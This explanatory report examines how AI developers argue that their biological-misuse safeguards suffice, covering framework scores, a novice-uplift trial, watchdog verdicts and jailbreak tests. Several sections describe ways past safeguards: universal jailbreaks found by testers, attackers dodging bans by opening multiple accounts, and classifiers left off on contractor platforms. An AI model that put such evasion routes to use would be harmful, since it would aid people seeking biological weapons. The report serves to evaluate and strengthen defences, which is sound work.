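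The number of accounts an attacker has matters in the same way for OpenAI, which relies heavily on bans. A ban may end the project of someone with one account, but an attacker with ten could expect to lose some and carry on.

None of the four developers states a limit on harm. xAI's numerical limit covers only how often the model answers. Anthropic forecast how often a public jailbreak would be available, but did not say how much harm to expect on the days when one was, or that it would withdraw the model if the forecast proved wrong.

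### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The same gap appears in the policies behind these claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

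Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve companies would score 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine, including Anthropic, were almost all below 10%. Many companies describe the outcomes they want to avoid. Meta scored 75% on that criterion for listing the catastrophes it must "strive to prevent" in each area, and xAI scored 50% for naming more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company scored above 10% for combining the severity of harm with its probability. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm without giving a probability.

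In the invented example, this would be like defining a successful attack but leaving out the 0.01. Stelling and colleagues also found almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

They also report that no framework has a measurable threshold for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This seems unfair to xAI, whose limit of 1 in 20 is at least measurable.

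Google DeepMind lost points between versions. Its September 2025 framework formally allows it to justify a release by how little risk the model adds relative to competitors' models, which makes a risk tolerance harder to determine. If a rival's unprotected model already adds 0.4 successful attacks a year, another 0.04 looks minor, although it is four times the limit in the example.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, not the system cards or safeguards reports, so a company could score badly and still explain itself well when it released a model. They checked whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. These limits cast little doubt on the result for risk tolerances, where all the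 scores are low and the companies' own statements at release have the same gap.

### Whether the risk can be quantified

The developers' main reply is that nobody can quantify this risk because, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said, there are no historical data to calculate it from.

They are right about the estimate. Nobody knows whether 10 or 1,000 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and in the invented example that difference alone moves the result from well within the tolerance to far outside it. A precise figure could also do harm, because a company under pressure to release could choose the assumptions that let it pass. Stelling and colleagues partly support the developers, suggesting that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, whereas companies could simply copy good governance from other industries.

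But the reply confuses the estimated likelihood of an attack, which depends on facts that nobody fully knows, with the likelihood at which a company would refuse to release its model. The company can set that limit without any statistics. If its estimate is then too uncertain to compare with the limit, the honest conclusion is that it does not know whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The companies also already make quantitative judgements. Anthropic could not have moved its rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" without some idea of how the two differ. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to define measurable levels of risk for the regulator, so it can hardly claim that defining them is impossible.

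A risk tolerance can be qualitative rather than a probability, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers accept qualitative arguments. A company could promise, for example, to withdraw a model if testers with no biology training and a budget of $30,000 got reliable help with any critical step on its list within two weeks. That promise includes no estimate of deaths, but a test could show that the company had to withdraw the model. "Significant obstacles" and "sufficiently minimize" are also qualitative, but they do not define what would count as a failure.

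### What a laboratory trial adds

The best public evidence on one of the missing inputs, how much a model helps a novice, was published in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off.

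The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being either a large handicap or a large benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

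Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

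The trial also suggests that expert judgement, which supplies most of the inputs in the example safety case, can be unreliable. When planning the study, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of novices would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected AI to more than double the rate.

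The trial produced a range for uplift, which is enough to estimate risk, although a developer could cite all this as proof that uplift is too uncertain to quantify. The table applies the pooled estimate to the invented example, with 100 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and a tolerance of 0.01 added successes.

| AI multiplies success by | Added successes a year, unprotected | Left if safeguards stop 90% | Share that safeguards must stop |
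|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | None | None | None |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.042 | 0.004 | 76% |
| 2.62 (high end) | 0.162 | 0.016 | 94% |
| 5 (the original example) | 0.4 | 0.04 | 97.5% |

Safeguards that stop 90% of the added successes would be sufficient under the central estimate but not at the high end. Because of this uncertainty, a company that wants to be confident of staying within its tolerance would have to plan to stop 94% of them, even though the most likely requirement is 76% and the true one may be zero.

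These figures should not be used to judge any real model. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested separate skills, not a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Small gains could also compound over a long project. If a weapon required five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance would rise nearly sixfold. The trial found no sign of this, since the pooled analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for completing all three core tasks, but those tasks are a small part of an attacker's work.

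For models released since then, the high end of the range should therefore be above 2.62, and a developer would have to argue for its own figure. It could publish the range alongside its risk tolerance and say which end it used for its decision. If it could not make its safeguards strong enough for the high end, it could still release the model, but only by openly accepting more risk or explaining why it considers the high end implausible.

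## How watchdogs graded the claims

No developer has said how much risk it would accept, so outsiders had to choose their own standards for judging the claims. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch asked whether each company's argument was sound. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) asked whether OpenAI had set an example for others. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which has since had two more editions, a panel of experts graded each company's overall approach to safety. All these graders worked mainly from documents the companies had written.

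### Stein-Perlman's objections to OpenAI's argument

Stein-Perlman reviewed ChatGPT agent the week after its release in July 2025. He thought OpenAI had shown that its safeguards were moderately robust. But he also thought sophisticated users might well have more success bypassing them than the test figures indicated.

He mainly doubted OpenAI's assumption that users could not jailbreak the system persistently. OpenAI expects an attacker to need help for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once does little to weaken its argument, but one that keeps working would defeat it. UK AISI later found a way past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, which partly supports him, but an attacker would also need the jailbreak to keep working after OpenAI's fixes.

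He also doubted that bans would work, because he expected people to use multiple accounts. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI bans each account after three days of dangerous questions, an attacker who needs 60 days of help would need 20 accounts. Opening them would be a nuisance if each took only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each took an identity document that OpenAI could match to the earlier bans.

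OpenAI says it tries to detect people who use several accounts. But for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it did not publish how many accounts a tester could open without being detected, although its own policy suggests measuring this.

### His comparison of four developers

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman compared the misuse safeguards of all four developers on AI Lab Watch. He wrote that OpenAI "and especially Anthropic" had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were pretty robust, though not a full, valid safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and he called xAI's claims dubious. He allowed that xAI might have chosen narrow but effective filters, in which case it would have intended Grok 4 to answer the question about a nerve agent.

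He added that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate "if enabled", but that it was unclear whether they were always running. At the time, Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms, and the company did not disclose this for another year.

Stein-Perlman's verdicts are fairly lenient, partly because he considers misuse of hosted models a small problem compared with stolen weights or AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He argues that a company only has to keep its model from being more helpful than what attackers can already get, such as open-weight models, stolen ones and those with weak safeguards. He also thinks companies largely know how to build the safeguards, and that everyone will notice the danger before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

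The last of these reasons is less convincing for biology than for most kinds of misuse. Fraud and hacking usually produce many small incidents before a large one, whereas the first clear sign of a biological attack might be an outbreak.

His verdicts also cover only the first round of claims. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, and his companion site on companies' safety claims two weeks earlier.

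### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's review

NTI's reviewer, Teran, was much more favourable about the same product. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for its detailed system card, extensive external red-teaming and continued monitoring for misuse. She also welcomed a July meeting on biodefence to which OpenAI had invited government researchers and non-profit organisations. She likened OpenAI's three categories of biological content to a traffic light.

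Teran asked how well the traffic-light system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for its trusted access programme without shutting out legitimate work, and how quickly the company could detect and stop someone trying to exploit the system. These are the hardest questions, and she left them open. Without answers, nobody can say whether the safeguards are sufficient, so her review is best read as approving OpenAI's approach but not its conclusion.

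The system card already contained some evidence on jailbreaks. Teran praises the red-teaming but does not discuss what it found, including UK AISI's seven universal jailbreaks. She also writes that OpenAI "discovered" that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with an AI system. OpenAI was more cautious, acknowledging that its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about the attacker.

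### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers evidence drawn from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. In July 2025, six reviewers graded seven companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

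No domain covers whether biological safeguards are sufficient. The three closest are risk assessment (how well a company tests for dangerous abilities), current harms (mostly how models perform on safety benchmarks) and safety frameworks (what the company promises in its policy). The table shows the grades for July 2025, December 2025 (from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and July 2026.

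| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B, C+ | B-, C+, B- | C, C+, B- |
| OpenAI | C, B, C+ | B, C-, C | C, C+, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C-, C+, C+ | C+, C, C | D+, C+, C |
| Meta | D, D, D+ | D+, D+, D- | D+, D+, C- |
| xAI | F, D, D- | D+, F, F | D+, D+, D |

On the July 2025 scale, a C meant a "moderate degree of confidence" that a safety framework would prevent catastrophic risks, and a D meant low confidence.

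Small changes between editions mean little. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers for each domain. If only three took part and one raised a grade from C to B, the average would rise by a third of a point, enough to turn a B- into a B. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July 2026. The results table in the 2026 edition shows this as a drop from C+ to C, though the grade is still C+ in the accompanying text.

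### What the index found about biology and safeguards

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel commended Anthropic for being the only company to run a trial with human participants on how its leading model affected bioterrorism risk. The panel also found that every company's models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that no company had commissioned independent experts to check its internal safety tests. According to the evidence sheets, Google's reward programme for reporting abuse excluded jailbreaks, so Google DeepMind lacked one of the ways Anthropic hoped to learn of jailbreaks before attackers used them.

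The panel had little evidence about the safeguards that the new claims depended on. It graded OpenAI on o3, which came before ChatGPT agent, and xAI on Grok 3. It graded Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, but two of the three robustness indicators used older Claude models. In one, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried automated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 50 harmful prompts and succeeded with 36% of them. In the other, a UK AISI competition, attackers succeeded in 1.45% of their chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released both models before it introduced its ASL-3 protections.

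The Future of Life Institute dropped both tests in December because nobody could repeat them on newly released models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that cover risks including jailbreaks and bioweapon misuse. This made the comparison more consistent, but a combined benchmark score cannot show how long a determined attacker would need to get past a company's biological filters.

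The panel's December criticism dealt more directly with whether the safeguards were sufficient. The panel found that companies often described their safeguards only at a high level or through examples, with little evidence of how they worked in practice. It advised Anthropic to provide clearer evidence that its safeguards could "meaningfully mitigate the risks they target". It objected that companies' biology testing mostly covered specific tasks, with little testing under adversarial conditions or in realistic use. It also noted that Anthropic had not run a human trial in its latest round.

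By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that no company had run such a trial for the flagship models it was grading. That standard is strict, because the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published that February, used models from mid-2025. But it is reasonable to expect new trials when models improve this quickly. The panel rated Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, "despite this being a severe threat vector", although the company had risen to fourth overall.

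The panel's membership may also affect the grades. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This could make all the grades harsher but is less likely to change which company ranks highest.

Mistral, the French developer ranked last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that these companies' customers can build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair point about business customers, but someone who wants a biological weapon would not add controls.

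### Why the verdicts differ

Teran and Stein-Perlman mostly agreed on what OpenAI had done, and both wondered whether the safeguards would hold up against jailbreaks. Their verdicts differed but did not conflict, because they applied different standards. Teran compared OpenAI with the rest of the industry, where hardly anyone had published a comparable plan, while Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI's argument proved its conclusion.

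They did disagree on one factual question: whether OpenAI can stop a persistent attacker. Teran thought a weapons project would take long enough to make detection and intervention feasible. Stein-Perlman expected a banned user to come back under another name. A test in which red-teamers tried to keep a project going for weeks despite bans would help settle this. OpenAI's published test covered two days of traffic, and the company did not report whether anyone had tried to return.

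Google DeepMind also drew seemingly conflicting verdicts because the graders were judging different things. In December, the Future of Life Institute's panel graded the company's framework, which covers what it promises to do in general, and gave it a C+, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Four months earlier, Stein-Perlman had complained that the company disclosed almost nothing about one release, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The index used Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google DeepMind's flagship, a model the company had released on the grounds that it lacked dangerous capabilities.

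The Future of Life Institute's panel and Stein-Perlman also differ in how they judge companies that disclose little. The panel gave xAI a zero for risk assessment when it published no safety tests for Grok 3. Stein-Perlman called xAI's unexplained filters dubious but said they might work. His approach is better for judging how dangerous a model is, because a company may have good safeguards it hasn't disclosed, while the panel's puts more pressure on companies to publish. Without that pressure, they would gain by publishing nothing.

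### Broken promises and rewritten ones

Most accusations that a developer broke its own policy have concerned the security of model weights, as in Oliver Habryka's dispute with Anthropic. Violations are harder to allege for biological safeguards because the standards are so vague. The clearest known lapse, the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, became public because the company reported it.

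Watchdogs have complained more about companies rewriting their promises. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even so, Anthropic's framework received its highest grade yet, a B-, because reviewers still considered it the most detailed.

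For biology, the retreat matters less than critics suggest, at least for now, because Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But it has weakened its promise to stop if those protections aren't enough.

### The bias in grading documents

Critics can object in detail only to safeguards that a company has described. Stein-Perlman could make two precise objections to OpenAI because it had explained how its bans and jailbreak defences were supposed to work. He could say little about Google DeepMind's safeguards except that the company had not described them. A reader who counted the objections might conclude that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, even if they were not.

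A company that discloses more can also score lower if the grader doesn't review what it disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets for July 2025 included SaferAI's scores for how well companies proved that their deployment measures were sufficient. Anthropic got 25%, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 50% each. Anthropic was the only one of the five that had by then published a report arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, but SaferAI scored only the companies' frameworks.

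The overall index has the opposite bias, because information sharing is one of its six domains and disclosure also affects the others. The Future of Life Institute told its panel how long each company's documents were. Anthropic's system card ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on the most serious risks, while Google DeepMind's ran to 17 pages, with 8 on those risks.

Removing the information-sharing domain from the July 2025 scores shows how much it matters:

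| Company | Published score | Score without information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.07 |

The top three stay in the same order, but xAI falls just behind Meta. Disclosure similarly affected xAI's risk assessment grade, which rose from F to D in December. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had shared more about its process. This is an improvement, but it does not mean that Grok had become harder to misuse.

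### Rankings and measured strength

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's index ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. FAR.AI's attacks on the companies' safeguards that month offer a partial check on this ranking, because they measured how the safeguards performed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the leading Claude and GPT models, some for Gemini and the most for Grok, which fits the index's order.

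With only four companies, this is weak evidence that grades predict robustness. A random ranking had a 1 in 12 chance of fitting the results, since Claude and GPT tied and two of the 24 possible rankings would therefore have fitted. A connection is still plausible, because a company that invests heavily in safeguards has more to write about.

The index is a poor guide to how much the developers differ. Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.36 above xAI, but in FAR.AI's tests it was closer to xAI than to OpenAI. There, 46% of expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, compared with 77% for Grok and none for GPT.

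Disclosure and robustness are less closely linked in biology. None of the universal jailbreaks for the current Gemini and Grok models worked there. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters, but they rejected nearly all openly dangerous biology requests. xAI had disclosed more than any of the other developers about which steps towards a weapon it tries to block, yet its filters let through almost one in five such requests.

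FAR.AI did not test Meta's models, so its results cannot be used to check Meta's rise to fourth place. Anthropic did well on both disclosure and robustness, but neither measure could have revealed the lapse on its contractors' platforms. FAR.AI attacked the public service, where the classifiers were running, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before Anthropic disclosed the lapse.
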